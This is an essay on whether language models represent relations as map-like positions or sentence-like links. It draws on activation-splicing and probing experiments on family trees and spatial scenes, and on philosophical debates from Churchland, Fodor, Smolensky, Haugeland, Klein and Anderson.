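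In one test, the researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a prompt where Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. If the activations at a name recorded a fact such as "her mother is Daisy", Eve's mother would still have been Daisy. Eve took Beth's whole place in the family, including the link in the second sentence, where the activations still came from the word "Beth". When asked to name Alice's daughter, the model divided its probability between Beth and Eve.

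This suggests that the activation at a name has two parts, one for the name and one for the role:

activation(name, role) ≈ f(name) + g(role)

If so, the difference between two roles should be the same for every name. Qin and colleagues estimated this difference from two prompts, one with Daisy as the grandmother and one with Daisy as the granddaughter. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels f(Daisy) and leaves the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles.

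That is better evidence for role-filler independence than the earlier binding experiments, because any woman in these prompts can be the grandmother or the granddaughter. The exchange worked in most settings, but the failures Qin and colleagues list include all three settings about places (east–west, north–south and ahead–behind), where a map would seem most natural. They suspect that tokens after the names keep copies of the original roles, which conflict with the edited ones.

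### Where Carol's activations put her

The key experiment used two prompts that differed in one word. Beth is Alice's daughter in the first prompt and Alice's mother in the second. Carol is Beth's daughter in both, which makes her Alice's granddaughter in the first and Alice's sister in the second. Qin and colleagues copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt into the first.

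If these activations contain only Carol's link to Beth, the move should change nothing, because that link is the same in both prompts. The model would combine it with the first prompt's link between Alice and Beth and still answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If the activations contain Carol's place in the tree, the move should transfer that place, and the model should answer that Carol is Alice's sister.

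With exact ages, we can put numbers on the two predictions. In the first prompt, Alice is one year older than Beth, and Beth is one year older than Carol. The second prompt changes only the first statement, making Alice one year younger than Beth. The table gives ages relative to Alice.

| | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | −1 | −2 |
| Second prompt | +1 | 0 |
| Combined activations, if the model stores links | −1 | −2 |
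| Combined activations, if the model stores positions | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, Carol is the same age as Alice and a year older than Beth, although both prompts make her a year younger than Beth. If the model stores positions, the relationship between Beth and Carol should therefore change as well as the one between Alice and Carol.

The answers generally matched the prediction for stored links. Carol remained Alice's granddaughter, and Qin and colleagues report similar patterns across the other settings and models. They conclude that the models mainly store something like a graph, with a link for each stated relationship, and combine the links when asked.

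The second prompt leaves the answer open in seven of the 14 settings, including all three about places. For example, if the library is west of the museum and the museum is east of the station, the library could be on either side of the station. A model with stored positions would then have no definite competing answer. The results in those settings still favour links, but the best evidence comes from kinship, exact ages, signed interactions and equivalence.

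### Signs of a stored position

Some answers moved towards the other prediction, most clearly in family trees. Qin and colleagues reversed the move by putting "has daughter Carol" from the granddaughter prompt into the sister prompt. Gemma-3-27B then answered two of the four questions they show as if Carol were still a granddaughter, but its answer to another question about Alice and Carol followed the links. Some of Llama-3.1-70B's answers deviated even when the move was in the original direction.

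One explanation is that the moved activations include a copy of the first link. *Slot Machines* (2026) makes this plausible, because it reports that the tokens for one entity also carry information about the entity before it, which the model can use to relate the two. But a copied link doesn't readily explain why the move also disrupted the model's answer to the remaining question, which concerned only Beth and Carol. Their link was the same in both prompts. Based on the last row of the table, we would expect this disruption if the model stored a position.

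Llama-3.1-70B's activations fit a mixture of formats. At the word "daughter" in the second sentence, they varied with both relationships, while at "Carol" they seemed to vary mainly with the latest one. The model may therefore partly combine the relationships as it reads. Qin and colleagues don't know why it relies on the combined relationship for some questions and not for others, but suggest that the statistics of the training text may explain it.

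Stored positions may also be easiest to detect in family trees, because both prompts there imply a definite relationship. Qin and colleagues also saw occasional shifts in the order settings, but couldn't interpret them well because the models often fail to answer "Unknown" when a prompt doesn't determine the order.

### A false memory that works in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model with separate names and roles has to find Beth's role, follow the link to her mother's role, and then find the name attached to it. Attention could do the first and last steps. It selects earlier tokens by their key vectors and takes information from those tokens' value vectors. The name would need to be in the key when the model looks up Beth's role, and in the value when it looks up her mother's name.

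Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging keys or values over prompts with different names, which removes the information about who is who. The model could still answer when the names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but not with the opposite arrangement. In Gemma-3-27B, about 1% of the keys and values were enough to answer, though at some stages of the search the model could also answer using the discarded ones.

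They then edited only the look-up from role to name. They replaced the relevant values at the token "Alice" with those for "Daisy" from another prompt and left all the keys unchanged.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Alice's daughter? | Beth | Beth |
| Who is Beth's mother? | Alice | Daisy |

No single family tree can produce the answers in the last column. A tree has one line between Beth and her mother, and both questions are about that line. If someone replaces "Alice" with "Daisy" at the top of the line, Daisy becomes Beth's mother, but the tree no longer shows that Alice has a daughter. If both names stay, Alice should be as good an answer as Daisy to the question about Beth's mother. A list can contain both "Alice's daughter is Beth" and "Beth's mother is Daisy", and the conflict goes unnoticed until someone compares them. Camp draws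 this contrast between lists and maps.

However, the contradiction may lie only in the names. Suppose a street atlas lists Alice Street at square B4 in its index, but the map has "Daisy Street" printed there. Someone who starts from the index and someone who starts from the map will disagree about the name, even though every street is in the right place. Similarly, the edit could have made the model's index and labels disagree without changing the links between roles. The false memory is therefore evidence against a map with the names built in, but not against a map of nameless roles with an index.

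The direction also depends on how the researcher asks. With yes-or-no questions, Qin and colleagues edited the keys instead, and the model accepted both that Beth's mother is Daisy and that Daisy's daughter is Beth. Such a question contains both names, so the model may only need to look up roles from names. The one-way error resembles the reversal curse, but the unedited model could answer in both directions.

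### A cognitive map or a symbol-processing machine

Qin and colleagues call their result a cognitive map. They also say that the models approximate a classical symbol-processing machine, which applies rules to structured symbols.

They use "cognitive map" broadly, to mean any internal representation of recurring structure that supports flexible behaviour, and compare it with theories in which the hippocampus represents an environment's structure separately from its particular contents. The separation of names from roles fits those theories well. The result is less map-like in the narrower sense that matters for format, because these models mostly had to derive the relation between Alice and Carol.

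A graph can still count as a map of connections, but with only three people and two links, it is hard to tell apart from a short list. If ▲, ■ and ● stand for the three roles, the graph links ▲ to ■ and ■ to ●, while the list contains "▲ has daughter ■" and "■ has daughter ●". Both have the same reusable parts and require the same steps to connect ▲ with ●, so none of these experiments distinguishes them.

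The comparison with a symbol-processing machine is closer. Names and roles are separate and can change independently, and the same procedure works for invented names. But the experiments don't isolate a part for the relation itself, such as a vector for "has daughter" that would have the same effect between any two people. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a code that binds entities, relations and attributes together, which would supply the missing part. Qin and colleagues didn't test other properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues associate with a language of thought, such as separate symbols for "or" and "if". Qin and colleagues stress that the symbolic description is approximate, and they suspect that much of a model's flexibility comes from the ways it departs from that description.

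It's also unclear what the roles are. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, argues that models find a stated fact by its order of mention. Zhou gave models lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and measured the average difference in activation at the end of the prompt between questions about the first fact and questions about the second. If Zhou is right, adding this difference when the model is asked about the first fact of a new list should make it answer about the second. Across all pairs of facts, such changes produced the predicted answer in 84.1% of cases with Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% with Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did.

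The code follows the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. After "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", a question about Carol produced the code for the second fact in at least 96% of cases, although Carol is the third person named. For facts like "Alice loves Bob", the activations depended on which fact the question was about and which of the two people it asked for.

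Qin and colleagues' "grandmother" might therefore just be the first person in the first fact. They ruled out codes for a token's position in the text by exchanging those positions and finding that the answers hardly changed. But none of their controls changed the order in which the text introduced the people, and every prompt linked the first person to the second and then the second to the third. Zhou's facts had no person in common, so that work can't explain how a model follows a chain.

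A researcher could test whether the role code represents a person's place in the family or the order of mention by reversing the sentences to "Beth has daughter Carol. Alice has daughter Beth." The researcher would take the role part of Alice's activation from this prompt and add it to a name in the prompt with the usual order. The model would then treat that person as the grandmother if the code represents place in the family, or as someone from the second fact if it represents order of mention.

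### Spatial directions in described scenes

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, conclude that the model's representation is much more map-like. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the sentence identified the relation almost perfectly. They argue that the directions for these relations form the axes of a space, where opposites such as "above" and "below" point in opposite directions and combinations such as "above and right" are close to the sum of their parts.

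The table shows how far layer 24 was from that ideal, before and after principal component analysis (PCA) reduced the vectors to a few dimensions. An angle of 0° means perfect alignment, and 90° means no alignment.

| Comparison | Full activation space | After PCA |
|---|---|---|
| "Above" and "below" as opposites | 63° | 12° |
| "Left" and "right" as opposites | 15° | 5° |
| "In front" and "behind" as opposites | 84° | 6° |
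| "Above" plus "right", compared with "diagonally above and right" | 67° | 7° in two dimensions, 28° in three |

PCA probably accounts for part of the improvement, because it discards much of what the vectors share and so makes pairs look more opposed. At the extreme, any two different vectors of equal length become exact opposites when projected onto the difference between them. The effect is weaker with six relations and three dimensions, but a fair test would apply the same reduction to the vectors for six unrelated words. The sums may also have a simpler explanation. A sentence with "above and right" contains both words, so its activation could combine their meanings without placing anything in a space.

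Tehenan and colleagues also pushed the activation along each direction just before the model named the relation. The answer changed as intended in 74.3% of cases, with a success rate of 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens, but "to the left of" does too and always worked, while "behind" is a single word and rarely worked. Because the model only had to name a direction, the push may have made the direction word more likely without changing where the model represented the objects.

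The activations at the objects' own names are more relevant to a layout. In the reduced space, they clustered by where the sentence placed the object, and the clusters for the second object mirrored those for the first. This shows that a name's activation can record which side of the other object the named object is on. But none of the tests covers a relation that the text left unstated, such as where a book is relative to a table when the text relates each only to a cup.

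The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model could store "cup above table" as a link, use a geometric code for the label "above", and still combine links only when asked. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the task, because one sentence about two objects gives the model nothing to combine. The methods also differ. A probe can find a direction that the model never uses to relate objects, while the splicing experiment depends on the model's answers. Model size could matter too, as the 3-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the models in which Qin and colleagues found reliable inference.

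We don't yet know whether the kind of relation matters. The places in Qin and colleagues' prompts lie along a single line, without distances, and no prompt combines north–south with east–west. Two links also can't contradict each other, so a layout would do little to keep them consistent. Among facts stored in the weights, the evidence for a shared layout was strongest where many facts constrained one another. It might also be stronger for a prompt that describes a whole town.

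### An experiment to separate links from positions

A better test would apply the splicing method to places in two dimensions. Suppose the first prompt reads: "From the library, go 3 km east to the bank. From the bank, go 4 km north to the school." The second prompt is the same except that the bank is 3 km west of the library. The researcher moves the activations for "4 km north to the school" from the second prompt into the first, then asks the model where the school is relative to the library and to the bank.

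| What the model uses from the moved activations | School, from the library | School, from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Only the link to the bank | 3 km east, 4 km north | 4 km north |
| That link and a copy of the first link | 3 km west, 4 km north | 4 km north |
| The school's position relative to the library | 3 km west, 4 km north | 6 km west, 4 km north |

The test needs the question about the bank because a model would give the same answer about the library whether it had copied a link or stored a position. Repeating the test with more places and with routes that form loops would show whether models switch from using links to using positions when a description becomes dense enough.

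The test also needs a case where stored positions certainly exist, to confirm that it can detect them. Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, built such a case by adding a separate store to Qwen3-1.7B. The store holds each object's coordinates, rotation, size and shape, and the model updates them as it reads. Before the model answers a spatial question, a special token hides all the earlier text, so the answer must come from the store. Swapping the school's entry in such a store should produce the result in the last row of the table.

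A researcher could also hide text from an ordinary model by blocking its access to every token about the bank and the first link, then ask for the direction from the library to the school. The model could still answer if it had stored the school's position, but if it combines links only when asked, it would be missing one. It could also succeed by using a copy of the first link at a later token, so the researcher would also need the splicing test, which can distinguish a copied link from a stored position.

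## Whether a vector code is a map, a set of sentences or neither

The family-tree experiments couldn't distinguish a graph from a short list. Better experiments may help, but researchers also have to decide what would make a vector a map or a sentence. Philosophers were arguing about this long before transformers. Some hold that trained networks contain maps, others that vectors can have the structure of sentences, and others that a network's code is neither. Still others doubt that evidence could settle the question.

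### What a linear probe leaves open

A property is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of an activation's numbers gives the property's value. Each neuron in the next layer also starts with a weighted sum, so the network could probably get the information in one step too. Linear decodability shows that the information is easy to access, but not how the parts of the code fit together.

Suppose a probe recovers the east coordinate of town C from an activation. The activation could contain a layout with an east–west axis, a separate entry for C's coordinate, or a code for the sentence "C is 3 km east of A". The probe could succeed equally well with any of the three.

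For some relations, linear decodability may be evidence against a map. The distance from A to C is √((x_C − x_A)² + (y_C − y_A)²), and no weighted sum of the coordinates gives this for every pair of positions. A linear probe could read distances from a system that stored each one as a separate entry. So if a linear probe reads distances easily, the model may be storing them one by one or may already have calculated them.

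Researchers restrict probes to weighted sums because a more powerful probe could compute the answer itself. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a probe that recovers only the list of moves from Othello-GPT and works out the board from them. A linear probe is much less able to do this. But limiting how much work the probe does still concerns only how accessible the information is.

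### Churchland's maps of similarity

Paul Churchland argued, most fully in *Plato's Camera* (2012), that training turns a network's activation space into a map of abstract features. In a network trained on photographs, faces may lie in a different region from other objects, with men's and women's faces in different parts of that region. The activation for a new photograph is a point on this map, and the network classifies the photograph by that point's position. Distances on the map stand for similarities, so the map can represent things that have no location.

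Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that treating a concept as a position along certain axes gives us no way to compare two minds. Two people would share a concept only if their axes meant the same thing, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Two brains also have different numbers of neurons, so their spaces don't have the same number of axes.

Churchland replied that we can compare the distances between points and ignore the axes. Suppose one network has two units and another has three.

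| | Dog | Wolf | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Three units | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 5) |

In both networks, the distance from dog to wolf is 3, from wolf to trout 4 and from dog to trout 5. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found similar agreement between the distances in networks they had trained to classify colours, even though the networks had different numbers of units and received the colours in different codes.

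Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, because a matching shape doesn't determine what the points represent. Three cities could form the same triangle as the points for dog, wolf and trout. Likewise, when an algorithm matched colour ratings by their distances alone, the match didn't determine that the ratings were about colour.

This dispute is about content, so Churchland could be wrong about content and still be right about format. A separate problem for his view of format is that showing that activations are points in a space doesn't show that they form a map. Any set of vectors, even a random one, has distances between its members, so the network must also use those distances for the activations to count as a map.

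### When a network uses the distances

In *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026), Mallory counts a code as analogue if relations among its states mirror relations among the things represented, whether or not the system uses this structure. The code becomes a structural representation, something close to an exploited map, only when the system computes with those relations.

Mallory originally defined the mirroring as a partial isomorphism, which pairs each internal state with a different thing. After criticism from the philosopher Corey Maley, Mallory now prefers a homomorphism, which preserves the relations but allows several states to stand for the same thing. A homomorphism suits language models better because the Manhattan model's activation differs slightly each time the taxi reaches the same intersection, and a definition that required one state per intersection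 would needlessly exclude the model.

Mallory also distinguishes the medium from the format. The medium is all the ways the states can vary, while the format includes only the variation that the computations respond to. An activation with 4,096 numbers could therefore contain a two-dimensional map, if later processing used distances in those two dimensions. In the same way, the layouts of cities and colours could be maps even if they occupy only a small part of the activation space.

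Attention is the most obvious way for a transformer to use the distances between activations, because it multiplies vectors from two positions and so responds to a relation between them. Mallory thinks this makes the information in those distances available to the model, unlike in older recurrent networks, which compress the text into one state and have no such operation. The heads that compare the length of a line with its limit do what Mallory describes. But attention only compares activations at positions in the text, so the distance between Lyon and Marseille can't affect it when the prompt mentions only Lyon, unless some other activation represents Marseille.

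Mallory also argues against looking for a single format in the whole model. The numbers that identify tokens may be arbitrary labels, while later activations have analogue structure that only some operations use.

### Sentences made of vectors

A vector can also have the structure of a sentence. The tensor products that Smolensky introduced in 1990 can bind names to roles, and they may also describe how Othello-GPT binds squares to their contents. For example, John could be (2, 1), Mary (1, 3), the role of lover (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved (0.8, −0.6). The code for "John loves Mary" is then the tensor product of John and lover plus the tensor product of Mary and loved.

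| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| John × lover | 1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Mary × loved | 0.8, −0.6, 2.4, −1.8 |
| "John loves Mary" | 2.0, 1.0, 3.0, −1.0 |
| "Mary loves John" | 2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8 |

The two sentences get different codes, although they contain the same names and roles. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", we multiply each pair of numbers in its code by the lover vector:

0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2

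0.6 × 3.0 + 0.8 × (−1.0) = 1

The result is (2, 1), the vector for John. Using the loved vector instead gives (1, 3), the vector for Mary. Each step is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could read both names from this sentence-like code.

The answers are exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If the roles had a cosine similarity of 0.2, looking up the lover would give John plus a fifth of Mary, or (2.2, 1.6). The code would still have names and roles, but the system would sometimes confuse the roles, as language models confuse nearby tags in long lists.

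Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had anticipated such proposals in 1988. They argued, in Millière and Buckner's summary (*The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026), that a network either fails to explain productivity and systematicity or merely implements a classical symbolic system. Productivity is the ability to produce and understand endless new sentences. Systematicity means, for example, that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". On this view, if tensor products explain these abilities, they do so by implementing symbols, as voltages do in a computer.

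That may be a good reply to someone who offers networks as an alternative to the language of thought, but it isn't an objection to the claim that a network has a sentence-like format. If a network implements names that fill roles, it has that format, whatever the names are made of.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a more serious problem in 1990. A written sentence about John contains the word "John", but none of the four numbers in the code for "John loves Mary" belongs to John alone. They argued that a part that isn't present can't cause anything. This objection bears on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' requirement that the structure be in the vehicle. However, a part of a vector need not be a separate group of numbers. If later layers look up the lover in the way shown above, replacing John's product with Bill's will change who they retrieve as the lover without changing who is loved. Swapping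 binding tags in language models had this kind of selective effect.

The other side of the dilemma, that networks fail to be systematic, now has less support. Millière and Buckner describe tests with artificial data in which standard transformers combine known words in familiar structures almost perfectly, but almost completely fail to build new structures, such as deeper chains of prepositional phrases. Researchers later traced part of this failure to quirks in the notation the tests used for meanings, and transformers improved significantly when those quirks were removed. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages and it reached human accuracy on new instructions, though critics found that it failed on trivial variations.

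Tensor products suggest one reason why deeply nested structures might be harder to represent. If a name is a vector of 100 numbers and a role is a vector of 10, their tensor product has 1,000 numbers. Placing that product inside another role takes 10,000, which is more than most of the activations described here contain. Smolensky's scheme can represent nested sentences, but a real model would have to compress them and accept some errors.

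Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with compositional structure. They consider it an open question whether this amounts to a classical architecture with the hallmarks of a language of thought.

### A format with no public counterpart

John Haugeland doubted that sentences and images were the only options. In his 1991 essay *Representational Genera*, which Martin Roth summarises in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, he distinguished broad families of representations by the structure of what they represent. The sentence "The Earth is round" picks out an object and a property, whereas a silhouette of the Earth shows only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. Converting one into the other requires background knowledge. Photographing a written description doesn't convert it into an image of what it describes, because the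 photograph records only the words.

Haugeland also considered whether distributed representations, in which many items share the same resources, form a family of their own. *Distributed vs. local representation* gives the example of networks that use one set of weights for many associations. It also cites Haugeland's suggestion that the essence of such codes may be something other than how items are spread over units.

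The Manhattan model is a possible but inconclusive example of content that fits neither a sentence nor a picture. The vector direction for an intersection identifies the place and raises the probabilities of all the legal turns there. But a sentence can list those turns and a street plan can show them, so the example doesn't establish a new kind of representation.

Readers of Roth's summary raised two further difficulties. If a representation's content is the thing it refers to, a picture and a sentence can have the same content, so they differ in format after all. The families may also form a continuum, from scale models through photographs and underground maps to graphs and sentences. Distributed codes could then lie on this continuum rather than outside it.

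Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) offer a more practical argument for "neither". They classify formats by the computations that internal states can undergo, and expect some of the resulting formats to have no counterpart among public representations such as maps and sentences. This makes the claim testable, but anyone who calls a code "neither" still has to specify which operations it does and doesn't support.

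### Klein's argument from the transformer's design

Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, tries to narrow down which formats a transformer could use by asking what its operations leave unchanged. He distinguishes sublinear formats, which have no order (a bag of letters), linear formats, which have one order (a list), and supralinear formats, which have more structure (a tree, a graph or a two-dimensional array). He argues that human thought needs supralinear formats, whether sentences or maps. If transformers support linear formats at most, their format is neither sentence-like nor map-like.

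The argument starts with transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Apart from the position information that designers add to the tokens, their operations ignore order. If T is the transformer, X its input and P a reordering of the tokens, then

T(PX) = P T(X).

Without position information, such a model would treat "cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats" as the same collection of words. Labelling each word with its position fixes this, but the model still applies the same operations at every position.

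Most models that generate text also prevent each position from attending to later ones, so what they compute for the first n tokens stays the same when more text follows. This gives the positions an order, but Klein thinks it rules out any richer structure. "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant" begin with the same two words, but "fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. A parser would go back and place "fish" in the right kind of tree, but the transformer can't change its activation at "fish" once it reaches the later words that show which meaning is right.

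Klein acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive. Later positions could contain the structure of everything before them, but he sees no obvious mechanism for this and thinks it would require too much of each position. He archived the paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with, though he stands by its general argument.

The binding experiments suggest a mechanism in which no position has to hold the entire tree. A later activation can contain a pointer to an earlier one, which attention then follows. Such pointers are enough to represent a tree, since each new item can record which earlier item it belongs to. In the sentence about the rod, the activation at "need" could carry the information that "fish" is a verb, even though the activation at "fish" never changes.

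Klein's argument also applies to relations between positions much more than to the structure inside a single activation. In the Manhattan model, a single activation contains a plane in which angles correspond to bearings. Klein notes that programmers build graphs from unordered tables by adding the right operations. A transformer's basic format could similarly be a bag or a list that its learned operations use as a graph. Klein shows that the design doesn't supply such a format, but he doesn't rule out that training could produce one.

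### One format imitating another

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argued that behavioural evidence could never settle the question, because a change in the process assumed to operate on the images can compensate for any difference in their format.

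Suppose a system encodes a stimulus S with the process E, transforms the result with T and produces a response with D, so that the response is D(T(E(S))). Now let f translate each of its internal states into a state in another format, without giving two different states the same translation, and let f⁻¹ translate back. The imitation uses

E* = f E, T* = f T f⁻¹ and D* = D f⁻¹.

Applied in order, these give D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E. Each f⁻¹ f cancels, leaving D T E. Both systems therefore give the same response to every stimulus. They also pass through matching steps, so the imitation can reproduce reaction times if each of its steps takes as long as the matching step in the original.

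Anderson's example is an experiment in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. One theory says that they rotate a grid of filled and empty cells until the letter is upright. The imitation of this theory describes the letter in propositions about its lines and changes the stated angles a little at a time. It can update the angles directly, without translating them into a grid and back.

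In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. One of the fallacies he lists is the assumption that an invertible function links the states of competing theories. The objection is sound in at least some cases. A list can contain "C is somewhere north of B", but an ordinary map has to put C at a particular distance from B, so a single marker for C adds information that the sentence doesn't contain.

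Anderson accepted that theories can also differ in simplicity and efficiency. He thought these criteria might show whether the mind has one code or two, but not whether a code is pictorial or propositional. He made an exception for decisive physiological data, which he considered unlikely to become available.

### What interventions can rule out

Researchers can now get similar data from artificial networks. They can record and change every activation, which weakens Anderson's argument in two ways.

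His proof covers only the states that stimuli produce. An edit can create a state outside that set, and the proof doesn't establish what the imitation will do there. In the list of directions between four towns, changing only the sentence about B and C produces a contradiction. No map corresponds to the edited list, so f⁻¹ is undefined for it. A system that stores separate sentences can hold the contradiction and keep running, but a map can't represent it. The splicing experiments and the false memory about Alice and Daisy were informative because they created states that no ordinary text about one family would produce.

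Researchers also know how a transformer is built. Anderson had to assume that the imitation could translate quickly enough to keep up, and he admitted that knowledge of the physical implementation might rule this out. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if an imitation needed ten more layers than remained after the edited activation, we could reject it even if its predicted outputs were correct.

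However, interventions don't distinguish a map from a list of coordinates, in which changing an entry never creates a contradiction. Every edit to one has a matching edit to the other, and if calculations also take equally long with both, no test is left to tell them apart. Anderson thought that the distinction between formats becomes almost meaningless when their operations match this closely. That seems right for maps and lists of coordinates, although Camp would disagree.

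To claim that an edit moved C, researchers also need a translation of their own that specifies which activations count as which positions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, arbitrarily complex translations can match any neural network to any algorithm. If translations can be that complex, a successful intervention provides no evidence about how the network works.

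Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations. But that assumes models encode information linearly, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy without that assumption. The choice of translation can change what we find in the Othello network, whose board consists of "mine" and "yours" under linear translations but can equally well consist of "black" and "white" under nonlinear ones.

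Interventions therefore answer Anderson only in part. They can rule out a store of separate relations if researchers fix a simple translation in advance and show that it predicts the effects of new edits, but they can't single out one correct description of the remaining codes.

### Representation and error

A code can have a clear structure without representing anything, so we also need to know when an activation represents something. Millière and Buckner say the activation must carry information about that thing, the system must use this information, and there must be a standard by which the activation can be wrong. Many theories base this standard on the activation's function, meaning what evolution or training selected it to do.

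They propose a test for errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activation, and changing only that information to "singular" corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from a false representation. A similar test on the Manhattan model reinforced the taxi's true position, which corrected some of the model's illegal turns but not all.

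Millière and Buckner find converging evidence that language models represent syntactic features such as number. It is harder to establish that they represent the world, because predicting the next token doesn't obviously give an activation the function of tracking anything outside the text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argued in 2025 that later training for factual accuracy can give it that function. Millière and Buckner also think Othello-GPT appears to have a world model in a minimal sense based on Yildirim and Paul's definition. It remains controversial whether models trained on ordinary text exploit their correspondence with the real world.

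Their reading of Othello-GPT goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They take the change in predictions after a disc is flipped as a sign that the network responds to relations within its internal board. But the edit changes the contents of only one square, so it would work equally well if the network stored the board as 64 separate entries.

Some researchers set further requirements for a world model, such as global consistency or the ability to try out future moves before choosing one. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out future moves. Evidence of planning wouldn't reveal the world model's format either, since conventional planning programs can simulate the future with lists of sentences about what is true at each step.
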